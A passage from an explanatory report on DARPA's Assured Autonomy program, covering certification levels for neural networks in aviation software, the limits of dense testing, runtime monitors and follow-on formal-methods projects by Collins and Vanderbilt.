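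The program also hosted tools on a website, where users could run them without installing them. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), these "design studios" came with documentation, video demonstrations and examples. This made the tools easier to try, but a hosted service works only as long as someone maintains it. A downloadable copy like Vanderbilt's can outlast the website, although users may eventually have to update the software it depends on.

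### The teams' later judgments

In 2020, Cofer wrote that existing verification and certification methods essentially ruled out learned components in safety-critical aerospace systems. By 2023 he saw two possible ways to allow them. Both depend on the *design assurance level*, which grades civil aviation software by the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (none).

The first opportunity to use neural networks is at level D, where the worst effect of a failure is minor. Engineers could treat a network at this level as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. They might also have to document the training data, the network's basic design and the conditions in which it will operate.

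The second is for simple networks, potentially up to level A. Such a network would read a few well-defined numbers, each with a known minimum and maximum. Its developers would have to justify the claim that it has no unintended behavior, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. Dense testing soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Two inputs with 1,000 settings each give a million combinations, but eight inputs with 100 settings each, as for a network like Boeing's avoidance planner, give 10^16. Testing them all would take more than 300 years at a million tests a second. For networks with that many inputs, a verifier like Marabou is much more useful than a denser grid of tests.

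TaxiNet fits neither opening, since it reads images and its errors can steer an aircraft off the runway. According to Cofer's 2023 slides, engineers already have alternatives to networks for simple tasks, where a network mainly saves memory or computing time. Networks have a real advantage in perception, but he considers it the hardest area to verify. His assessment is more credible than DARPA's press account because he acknowledges these limits despite being a contractor with an interest in the program's success.

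Karsai, who led Vanderbilt's project, was also cautious. In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, he describes the project's approach as using verification "whenever possible", with monitors to indicate when a network isn't performing well. This fits the BlueROV2 work, which relied mostly on monitoring.

Independent assessments of the program are scarce. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed it in May 2022, just after its planned end, but described only its goals. The closest thing to regulatory involvement is a joint project between Collins and EASA, completed in April 2023. The project applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, checking, among other things, that the estimate rises or falls as it should when an input changes. This tested the methods in industry on a simpler problem than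 steering a vehicle, but Collins was assessing an approach it had helped promote.

Collins later joined another DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. According to Cofer, the program's premise is that current machine learning needs unsustainable growth in data and often lacks the necessary assurance. Collins's plan keeps the contracts, monitors and dynamic assurance cases from Assured Autonomy. It mainly changes the learned components, which would combine training on data with explicit symbolic reasoning so that engineers have more they can verify.
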